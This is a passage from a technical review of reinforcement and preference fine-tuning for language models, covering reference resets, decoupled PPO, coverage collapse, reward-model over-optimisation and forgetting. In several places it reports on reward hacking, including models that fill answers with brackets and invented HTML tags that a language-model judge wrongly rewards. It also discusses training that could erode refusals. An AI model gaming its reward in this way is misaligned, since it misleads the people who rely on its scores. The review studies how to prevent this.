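where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward for the prompt. After training on a batch, the latest model becomes the next $\pi_\beta$, and so the next sampler and reference.

The bias from using the average reward depends on $\beta$. Suppose half of the model's answers to a problem are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss sets a target change in log-probability of $+5$ for correct answers and $-5$ for wrong ones. No model can reach the first target, because answers that already have half the probability can at most double it, a change of $+0.69$. The exact targets are $+0.69$ and $-9.31$. With $\beta=1$, the loss gives $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, close to the exact $+0.38$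 and $-0.62$. The objective is therefore more accurate when each phase makes only a small change, and resets allow small changes to add up. Huang and colleagues prove convergence for versions of both REBEL and the Kimi method. They also list A\*-PO and SPO, which have similar losses but keep a fixed reference.

ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, resets its reference less often. It uses PPO-style clipping and a KL penalty towards a separate reference. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that a penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow learning, so they periodically replace the reference with a recent version of the model. The penalty can dominate because the reward for a correct answer is bounded and the KL divergence is not. Between resets, the reference can be much older than the model that generates the answers.

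### Does the anchor have to be the sampler?

Schulman, who led the work on TRPO and PPO, later helped revise the usual account of why PPO works. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) point out that the old policy in PPO has two jobs. It supplies the importance weights that correct for the age of the data, which only the behaviour policy can do, and it limits how far the policy moves in one update, which any recent policy can do. They call the policy that does the second job the proximal policy.

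Decoupled PPO uses a different policy for each:

$$L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\Big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\Big)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how much better an action was than expected. Suppose the behaviour policy took a good action with probability 0.2, and the policy has since raised this to 0.3. In ordinary PPO the ratio is already 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the action contributes no gradient. If the proximal policy is the latest one, the ratio starts at 1, the correction factor is 1.5, and the probability can rise to 0.36 before clipping stops it.

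To test this, Hilton and colleagues trained on 16 simple video games and delayed using the data by a fixed number of rounds. When the latest policy was used for both purposes, the incorrect weights made training unstable after even a short delay. When the behaviour policy was used for both, it restrained learning unnecessarily at short delays, although the extra restraint helped when the data were very old. Decoupled PPO lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the policy only has to stay close to some recent version of itself. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the TRPO experiments, where constraining updates relative to the behaviour policy helped, and suspect that such constraints were easier to tune at the time.

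With decoupled PPO included, the methods fill most of the possible combinations:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Which model anchors the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, IPO and SLiC | fixed dataset | starting model |
| TR-DPO | fixed dataset | recent version or moving average |
| Online DPO and online IPO | current model | starting model |
| IPO-MD | mixture of current and starting model | starting model |
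| TRPA | recent version | that version and a fixed reference |
| BPO, REBEL, Direct Nash Optimization, Kimi | recent version | the same version |
| ProRL | recent version | that version (clipping) and a reference replaced periodically |
| Decoupled PPO | older version | more recent version |

Decoupled PPO has become useful for language models because asynchronous training often uses answers from a model several versions old. In *AReaL* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, even a single answer can come from several versions, because the generator can switch to new weights partway through. *AReaL* shows that such an answer is equivalent to one from a single combined behaviour policy, so the correction factor still works. Hilton and colleagues used a moving average as the proximal policy in some experiments, but *AReaL* saves computation by using the model as it stood just before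 each training step.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied the maximum age of the answers, in training steps:

| Maximum age | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled | MATH 500, ordinary PPO | MATH 500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
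| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of 4 than with no limit, which suggests that those runs were unstable and that the exact size of each gap means little. But decoupling helped in every row from 4 onwards. The developers attribute this to an old anchor pulling the model back towards a worse version of itself.

Later systems have not settled on one approach. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach, uses decoupled PPO with the model just before each update as the anchor. *DORA* (2026) keeps the model that wrote each answer in the probability ratio and limits how old the answers can be, and *COPC* (2026) sets out an objective that clips relative to the outdated sampler. *LlamaRL* (2025) corrects for old answers with importance weights but departs from PPO's clipping, on the grounds that the trust-region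 theory behind it doesn't quite fit asynchronous training. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, including decoupling, looser clipping and a cap on answer age. A recent anchor doesn't make old answers as good as new ones. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older answers slowed the early part of training.

DPO, IPO and SLiC have no importance weights, so their reference serves only to limit how far the model moves. By Hilton and colleagues' argument, any recent model could serve as that reference. Using the sampler still has one advantage for these losses, because the squared margin approximates the KL divergence when the pairs are sampled from the reference. But if the reference and the sampler are only a few updates apart, they produce similar answers, and the approximation is almost as good.

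If human labels arrive 100 updates late, as in the earlier question, the results from decoupled PPO tentatively support using the latest model as the reference, rather than the model that wrote the answers. But those results come from reinforcement learning with importance weights, which correct for the age of the answers, and DPO has no such correction.

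## Why can resetting the reference reach answers that a fixed one misses?

By the $\beta/k$ rule, a fixed-reference run with a weaker penalty can have exactly the same optimum as a run with several resets, so any advantage of resets must come from the route training takes to that optimum. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with a fixed reference can pass through models that almost never write the best answer, and can then take an extremely long time to recover. Repeated resets avoid this detour, provided training solves each phase accurately enough.

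### Response coverage

For a prompt $x$, let $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ be the set of answers with the highest reward. The response coverage of a model $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of samples needed to see a best answer. Smaller values are better. If a model writes a best answer half the time on half of its prompts and once in 100 samples on the rest, its coverage is $(2+100)/2=51$, so the hard prompts dominate. Song and colleagues' coverage compares whole models, whereas this measure counts only the best answers.

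A developer who can score answers can improve on the starting model's typical answer without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If the starting model writes a best answer one time in six, 25 samples will include one 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues ask which training methods are similarly efficient. They call a method coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the starting model's coverage, the required precision and the complexity of the model class.

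Training on a model's own answers makes the best answer harder to reach, because the data contains only what the current model writes. If the model stops writing the best answer, no reward or label can favour it.

### A step that raises the reward and loses the best answer

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Its expected reward is 0.64. In the simplest kind of model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. An exact step of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, changes each score by

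$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-0.64\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=1$, the best answer's score rises by 0.036 and the second answer's by 0.156. The best answer is further above average, but the model writes the second answer six times as often, so the second gets more than four times the push. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the best answer loses out:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0 | Expected reward |
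|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| After 1 policy-gradient step | 0.098 | 0.666 | 0.235 | 0.698 |
| After 10 policy-gradient steps | 0.073 | 0.865 | 0.062 | 0.852 |
| After one completed phase, $\beta=1$ | 0.133 | 0.721 | 0.147 | 0.781 |

The expected reward rises at every step while the probability of the best answer falls. Huang and colleagues call an extreme fall of this kind coverage collapse.

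A completed phase multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The best answer always gets the largest factor, so its probability can't fall. If the reference is reset to the new model after each phase, the odds of the best answer against the second are $e^{0.1k}/6$ after $k$ phases. The best answer overtakes the second after 18 phases and reaches 90% after about 40.

Completing a phase takes many gradient steps, and the first does no better than REINFORCE. The KL penalty has no gradient while the model and the reference are identical, so the best answer's probability falls to 0.0985. By the second step, the penalty has begun to hold back the answer that gained most, and the best answer's probability rises to 0.0988. By the third, it is 0.1004, above its starting value, and it keeps rising towards 0.133. Resetting the reference after the first step would prevent this correction.

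The example requires an answer that is good but not best. If every answer to a single prompt is either right or wrong, the expected reward equals the probability of a best answer, so it can't rise while that probability falls. Coverage collapse on a single prompt is therefore a problem for graded rewards, which include most human preferences.

### Why a fixed penalty does not prevent the fall

To show how bad the fall can get, Huang and colleagues construct a single prompt with one answer worth 1, another worth $1-3\varepsilon$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ answers worth nothing. Here $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in expected reward that the developer is willing to accept. The starting model writes the best answer one time in six and the second-best one time in three, so its coverage is 6. Their theorem covers every strength of KL penalty towards the starting model, including none, and every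 learning rate up to 0.2. A model that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward and stays there must first pass through a model with coverage of at least

$$\tfrac17\,e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)},\qquad\text{and must take at least}\qquad \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}\ \text{ steps.}$$

At $\varepsilon=0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.2, coverage worsens from 6 to at least 390, and training takes at least 680 steps. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the best answer becomes rarer than one in 10 billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Without any penalty, training takes more than $10^{25}$ steps at $\varepsilon=0.001$. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate score for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between answers causes the failure.

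The exponential burden arises only when the developer cares about very small differences in reward. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bounds are too weak to rule anything out, and at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the second answer has a reward of 0.9997. A model that kept giving that answer would lose almost no reward, though it would still miss the best answer.

A KL penalty towards the starting model pulls only very weakly towards the best answer once that answer has become rare, even though the starting model writes it often enough. The penalty has to be small because it also holds the model back from improving. For a final shortfall of $\varepsilon$ in this construction, $\beta$ can't exceed about $2.2\varepsilon$. The penalty acts like a bonus of $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{start}}/\pi_\theta)$ for answers that have become rarer. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, an answer that had become a billion times rarer would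 get a bonus of at most about 0.0045. Its score update is also multiplied by its own tiny probability, which weakens the pull further.

Raising $\beta$ prevents both the fall and the improvement. In the three-answer example with a fixed reference and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the best answer a probability of 13%, however long training lasts.

### What repeated resets guarantee

Resetting the reference removes this conflict, because a strong penalty then limits only how far the policy moves in each phase. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). Mirror descent is a family of optimisation methods where each step maximises the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the last point. In APMD, each phase of training is one such step, and it only has to come close to the maximum.

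If training solves every phase exactly, the expected reward after $F$ phases falls short of the maximum by at most $\beta\log C/F$, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage. The probability of a best answer never falls on any prompt. Small errors spoil this only slightly. Suppose the model at the end of each phase is within a KL divergence of

$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,F^2\log(eF)}$$

of that phase's exact optimum. The final shortfall is then at most $\beta\log(2C)/F$. On a share of prompts of at least $1-1/(2\sqrt{\log(eF)})$, every model in the sequence writes a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did.

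For a starting model with coverage 6, $\beta=0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantees are:

| Phases $F$ | Largest shortfall | Prompts that keep at least half the initial probability | KL error allowed per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 62% | 0.00038 |
| 15 | 0.017 | 74% | 0.000003 |
| 600 | 0.0004 | 82% | 0.000000001 |

The permitted error shrinks quickly because errors from early phases carry over into later ones. The guarantee also applies to the $F=1$ row, which is a fixed-reference run. A single phase with a tiny $\beta$ would also have a small shortfall if training could solve it, but the lower bound shows that solving it can take exponentially many steps.

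This theorem holds for any kind of model, but Huang and colleagues need a simpler class, softmax linear policies, to show that gradient ascent can meet the tolerance. In these policies, a frozen network computes a list of features for each answer, and training changes only the weights, with one for each feature. The reward is also a weighted sum of the same features.

In policy optimisation, the gradient can be small because the model has stopped writing the answers it should learn from, although a small gradient normally means that training is nearly finished. With the paper's recommended penalty, each answer's probability under a phase's optimum is at most $e^4$ (about 55) times its probability under the current model, so the gradient can't vanish while the model is still far from that optimum. For a version of PPO without clipping, the paper proves that the total number of steps grows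 no faster than $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the features and reward weights.

The polynomial upper bound on steps with resets falls below the exponential lower bound for a fixed reference only when the tolerance is small enough. In the construction above, at $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the upper bound for resets is still about $10^{12}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a fixed reference needs at least 57 billion.

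A simulation gives a more practical comparison. It has 102 answers, one worth 1, one worth 0.8 and 100 worth nothing, and the starting model writes the best one time in 16. Both methods used exact gradients and a learning rate of 1:

| Reference | $\beta$ | Steps to reach a reward of 0.99 | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 | 1 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 | 30 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 | 52 |

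The run with 100-step phases reached 0.99 early in its thirtieth phase, as the formula for exactly solved phases predicts. The run with 10-step phases needed 52 phases, so it was clearly not finishing each one, yet it took less than a fifth as many steps. Solving each phase accurately is enough for the guarantee, but it was not the fastest choice here. Huang and colleagues also tried resetting after every step and every five steps, and both were slower than resetting every ten. They tuned the reset interval but tested the fixed reference with only one $\beta$, the strongest that left a small safety margin below the target shortfall, so tuning may account for part of the gap. They ran no experiments on language models.

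### Paired answers and online DPO

The result closest to BPO is for REBEL with the latest model as both sampler and reference. For softmax linear policies, REBEL's loss is a convex quadratic in the weights for any batch of answers, and the phase's exact optimum has a loss of zero, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a bad local minimum.

Huang and colleagues prove that this method is coverage-preserving. With $\beta=2B/\log(2C)$ and about $2B/\varepsilon$ phases, the numbers of steps and samples grow as $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The sample count hardly depends on the number of features, whereas the PPO version's sample count grows in proportion to that number. The Kimi loss with an average-reward baseline is also coverage-preserving, but its counts grow as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ because controlling its bias requires a stronger penalty and more phases. The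 original analysis of *REBEL* assumed that the sampling model covered good answers, but the new proof shows that the latest model keeps enough of the coverage it inherited.

Huang and colleagues also write a squared-loss version of online DPO, with its fixed reference, for observed rewards. They conclude that it is prone to coverage collapse, because it has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective. A shared optimum doesn't by itself imply a shared route, but in this case the steps match too. If the current model writes new answers for every update, and the gradient treats those answers as fixed data, the expected gradient is

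$$\nabla\mathcal L=-4\beta\,\nabla\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})\Big].$$

Each step is therefore a penalised REINFORCE step with the learning rate multiplied by $4\beta$, and the lower bound applies whenever the resulting rate is at most 0.2. The proof doesn't cover the usual DPO loss on preference labels, whose gradient depends differently on the margin.

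### How well does BPO fit the theory?

BPO uses labels rather than observed rewards. With a Bradley–Terry judge and enough pairs, a completed DPO phase still leads to the same optimum as in APMD. But one label carries much less information than a reward difference. Labels remain noisy even when the model is at the optimum, so the sample counts for REBEL don't apply to BPO. *REBEL* left open whether preference models could replace rewards without losing performance.

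A bigger problem is that the guarantee for resets doesn't cover BPO's most successful setting, which is one update per phase. With one update, the reference drops out of the gradient. In the theory, this is policy-gradient training without a penalty, the case with the worst lower bound. Preference labels don't stop the best answer's probability from falling in the three-answer example either. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the three answers to the model's own output 58%, 56% and 35% of the time, but a fully on-policy BPO step still raises the second answer's score more than four times as much as the best answer's.

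The high win rates in that setting are consistent with the theory, because the average reward rises during coverage collapse. A model can beat the human-written summary 89.5% of the time while becoming less likely to write an outstanding summary. To check for this, a developer could sample 100 answers per prompt from both the starting model and the trained model, then compare the best answer from each.

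With $F=2$ there is one reset, and each phase in the summarisation runs has 300 updates, which is closer to what the theory assumes. If training completes both phases in the three-answer example with $\beta=0.1$, the best answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.31 and then to 0.55. By the $\beta/k$ rule, one reset allows a penalty only twice as strong for the same final policy. The large theoretical advantage comes from many resets with a penalty that stays strong as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. BPO's runs with 6 or 15 phases resemble APMD more closely, although Xu and colleagues didn't measure how near each phase came to its optimum.

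BPO may have outperformed on-policy DPO because the baseline's penalty was too strong, so its lead doesn't show that the baseline's coverage collapsed either. In the three-answer example, a fixed reference at $\beta=0.1$ limits the best answer to 31%, even with perfect optimisation.

Ackermann and colleagues provide a better test by comparing runs with matched optima. Their fixed-reference run showed no sign of stalling on the learned reward, and resets helped only on the gold reward. Their explanation, which concerns the accuracy of the reward model, fits these results better than coverage collapse does.

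The definition of coverage is also hard to apply to open-ended writing. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions that all earn full reward, but a reward model that scores summaries on a continuous scale may give its top score to a single string. The starting model might write that string with a log-probability of −38, which makes its coverage about $3\times10^{16}$. The shortfall depends only on the logarithm of this number, but the error allowed in each phase is inversely proportional to the number itself, and no training run could be that accurate. An extension of the theorem helps by comparing the trained model with any chosen policy instead of the best possible one. That policy could write any of a large set of good summaries, and the allowed error would then depend on how well the starting model covers the set.

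The theory doesn't explain why BPO with a single adapter failed, either, because in a coverage collapse the expected reward goes on rising.

BPO uses one number, $F$, to set both how often the model generates new answers and how often the reference changes. A version that set the two separately, like the on-policy method that Huang and colleagues analyse, could generate new answers at every update but reset the reference only every ten updates, for example, so that the penalty has time to take effect.

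## How far can the model drift from its starting point before quality suffers?

No single distance marks the limit. A KL penalty towards the starting model guards against two problems. The model can learn to earn high scores from a judge that is no longer reliable, and it can lose behaviour it learned in earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests. How far the model can drift before the first problem appears depends mostly on the judge. Distance from the starting model is a useful but rough warning sign of the second.

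If the reference moves with the model, divergence from it no longer measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The total divergence can also exceed the sum of the divergences at each step, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. If a bell curve shifts by the same amount in the same direction in every phase, its divergence from the starting curve grows with the square of the number of phases. Ten phases with a divergence of 0.1 each would therefore give a total of 10, while ten steps in unrelated directions would give about 1. Training with a consistent judge is closer to the first case, because every phase favours the same qualities.

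The BPO loss doesn't measure total drift from the starting model, because its margins return to zero at each reset. To track it, a developer has to keep the starting model and regularly compare its probabilities with the trained model's.

### A test with a separate judge

In the summarisation experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, the gold reward model had 8 billion parameters. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries to train the learned reward model, and later compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries. These are the win rates:

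| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, periodic resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for the smaller model in each family and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. For the Pythia models, the team tuned the penalty separately for each method.

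In the same experiments, resets changed offline DPO by less than two points either way. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that DPO gains little because it has no separate reward model whose mistakes a reset could help avoid. That reasoning doesn't apply to BPO, where a reward model labels the pairs and an answer that it scores too highly wins its comparison.

Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a lower or gradually falling $\beta$ ruled out a weaker total penalty as the reason for GRPO's gain. The tests also count against ProRL's reason for resetting, which is to keep the penalty from dominating the reward, because a lower $\beta$ would do the same. The team instead attributes the gain to the accuracy of the reward model and has a theory of why resets improve it.

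Their argument is about steep peaks in the learned reward, where a small change to an answer, such as odd formatting, raises its score a lot. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, such a peak must be a mistake. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than $d$, but the reward model puts a gap of more than $K$ between some of them, with $K>d$. If the trained model writes such pairs with probability $P$, the reward model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

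$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(d)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $d=0.5$ and $K=3$, the excess is at least $0.22P$. A model that converges to a broad, flat peak produces few such pairs, so the reward model makes fewer errors of this kind on that model's answers.

Measurements on Pythia 1B fit the argument. After each reset, the gradient grew briefly and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the reward became less sensitive to small random changes in the weights, and the reward model's loss on the model's current answers fell. The next phase started from a region where the reward model was more accurate.

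This requires long phases. In runs of 1,500 updates, longer phases generally gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, but the team settled on 200 updates per phase because longer phases took too much compute. BPO got its best results with one update per phase, which leaves no time for the gradient to shrink, so flatter peaks can't explain those results.

The account is also incomplete for GRPO. At the same reward-model loss, runs with resets reached higher gold rewards than runs without them, so something besides accuracy must have helped. The theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The theory also doesn't rule out a broad peak in the wrong place.

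On AlpacaFarm, where resets brought no consistent gain, the team repeated the whole pipeline three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the starting model and the reward model:

| Run | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

Resets beat the fixed reference only in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model. If resets mainly protected against reward-model errors, they should have helped more in the other two runs. Three runs are too few to be sure, and each had at most 1,000 updates, which allowed only a few resets.

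### Penalising steepness directly

The last column in the table shows a method that needs no reference model. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the gradient, which steers training away from steep peaks. At each update, the code computes the gradient $g$, moves the weights a tiny distance $\varepsilon g$, and computes a second gradient $g'$ on the same answers. It then restores the weights and updates them with

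$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second gradient adds little to the total time. In the team's mathematics runs, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

A model with 3 billion parameters won 59.2% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm when trained with gradient regularisation, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The version with the highest win rate had no penalty on its distance from the starting point.

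How much damage drift does also depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, starting from an accuracy of 37.5%. In one set of runs, a fixed rule checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model scored the solution with the correct answer in front of it. The test accuracies were:

| Source of the reward | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
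|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Training against the fixed rule worked about as well without any restraint as with a KL penalty. Unrestrained training against the language model judge destroyed almost all of the starting model's ability. In similar runs with a smaller model, the answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. The team did not tune the KL penalty for these runs, so the exact gap between its results and those of gradient regularisation means little.

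### Staying where the reward model has data

If the danger comes from leaving the region where the reward model is accurate, a developer could try to mark out that region. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). In BSPO, the behaviour policy is the distribution of answers in the reward model's training data, not the model that wrote the current batch.

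Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token output with a single score. BSPO's reward model has both outputs. It learns to score preference pairs and to predict each next token in the answers it trains on. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as supported if the next-token output gives it a probability above zero. A network's predicted probabilities never reach exactly zero, so a working version needs a small cut-off instead.

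BSPO then changes the value that training assigns to each token. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward the model can expect if it continues the text $s$ with the token $a$:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate} & \text{if } a \text{ is supported,}\\ Q_{\min} & \text{if it is not,}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. Suppose $Q_{\min}$ is −5, a common word leads to a learned reward of 2, and a strange one leads to 6. Ordinary PPO shifts probability to the strange word, while BSPO values it at −5 however high the reward model's score. Once the trained model writes only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training, so the penalty has no further effect. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages good answers that the reward model can judge perfectly well, if the starting model seldom wrote them.

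In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, a reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those between answers with unsupported tokens. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, so other changes in the answers may account for part of the difference.

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO (with and without a KL penalty), a method that caps the reward, and two ensembles of reward models. The reward models had 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and at all three sizes BSPO reached the highest gold reward, while most of the other methods over-optimised. Unsupported tokens stayed rare under BSPO but became much more frequent under the other methods. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where training with a KL penalty had started to fail. It can't correct a reward model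 that is wrong about familiar answers, and it may fail on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data.

In BPO's experiments, the corresponding region is RM-deberta's training data, which stayed the same as the trained model changed. Keeping the model close to its latest copy doesn't keep it inside that region, because the copies can leave it too.

### What new labels can and can't repair

Retraining the reward model on recent answers keeps its training data close to what the trained model now produces. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much this helps over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, the latest model answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs of answers. A much smaller reward model learned from these labels, and 6,000 PPO updates followed.

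When each round's PPO training restarted from the SFT model, the results improved from round to round. In the first round the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same divergences. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

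Continuing from the latest model, as BPO does, worked much less well. The model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a weighted average of the latest model and the previous round's starting weights gave steady improvement, but didn't rescue runs that had already over-optimised severely. With a KL coefficient of only 0.0001 and thousands of updates per round, these models could exploit their reward model far more than BPO's can in a phase of 300 updates. A developer who continues from the latest model should still freeze the next copy before quality falls, because new labels may not restore it.

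New labels also don't correct the labeller's own mistakes, because the labeller makes the same mistakes about fresh answers. Suppose a labeller overrates answers with a certain feature by 0.02, and $\beta=0.1$. By the formula for completed phases, this error multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.2 in one phase, by 7.4 over ten phases and by about 400 over thirty. With a fixed reference, the factor would stay at 1.2 however long training lasted.

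*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tests an extreme version of this. In its DPO experiments, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, regardless of quality. The experimenters first gave the model a slight tendency towards superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In some runs, these traits became extreme. In one example, the sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle, but the coherence score assigned by a language model had fallen only slightly. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, a trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

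### Forgetting and refusals

Even a perfect judge of summaries would not detect a decline in the model's arithmetic. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially.

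The KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. Lambert recommends it as a practical measure and reports that it explains 96% of the variation in forgetting, but that figure comes from a small image-recognition experiment. It explained 71% for language models.

On this account, on-policy training forgets less because it finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model writes the correct answer A 20% of the time, the correct answer B 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes only the wrong answers, the model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, at a KL divergence of 1.4 from the original. Training it to imitate a dataset that contains only B also makes it always right, but at a divergence of 3.0. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training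 with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the original.

Another experiment tested whether learning from bad answers explained the difference in forgetting. On the chemistry questions, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers forgot as little as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference loss that learns from both good and bad answers, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. These results are a further reason to train on a model's own recent answers.

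The theorem doesn't cover preference training, though. With a right-or-wrong reward, training can stop once every answer is right, but a preference judge can still favour one acceptable answer over another, so fully on-policy BPO may keep changing the model. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't study online methods that train on answers from a slightly older version of the model, as BPO does when it has few phases.

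In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. The model forgot little or nothing when it generated new answers at the start of each epoch, but training only on the initial model's answers caused severe forgetting. If the same holds for preference training, generating new answers in a few phases might be enough to preserve most earlier skills.

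The source of the training answers mattered more than the fixed reference model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles, but gained half a point when trained with GRPO instead. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it trained on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions. It lost only 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 when it trained on a larger model's answers. Developers therefore have to test the abilities that matter as well as measure divergence.

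The evidence on refusals is more limited. The other tasks in these experiments included two safety datasets, but the published figures average them with mathematics and other skills. The experiments also rewarded correct answers, which does little to encourage compliance with dangerous requests. A judge that rates helpful answers higher might favour compliance, and each phase would then directly train the model to refuse less. Sampling from the current model would not prevent this. Xu and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reported win rates only for the task each model was trained on.

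### A moving anchor and a fixed one

Adding a penalty towards the starting model would put back the limit that BPO removes. Let $\lambda$ be the coefficient of this second penalty. Each phase then maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\beta)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}).$$

If the reward stays the same and every phase reaches its optimum, the model after $k$ phases is

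$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\left[1-\Big(\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}\Big)^{k}\right]\right).$$

The term in square brackets approaches 1 as the phases go on, so the model approaches the optimum of a fixed-reference run with coefficient $\lambda$. The moving anchor controls how fast it gets there. For two answers whose rewards differ by 0.2, with $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the better answer grow by these factors:

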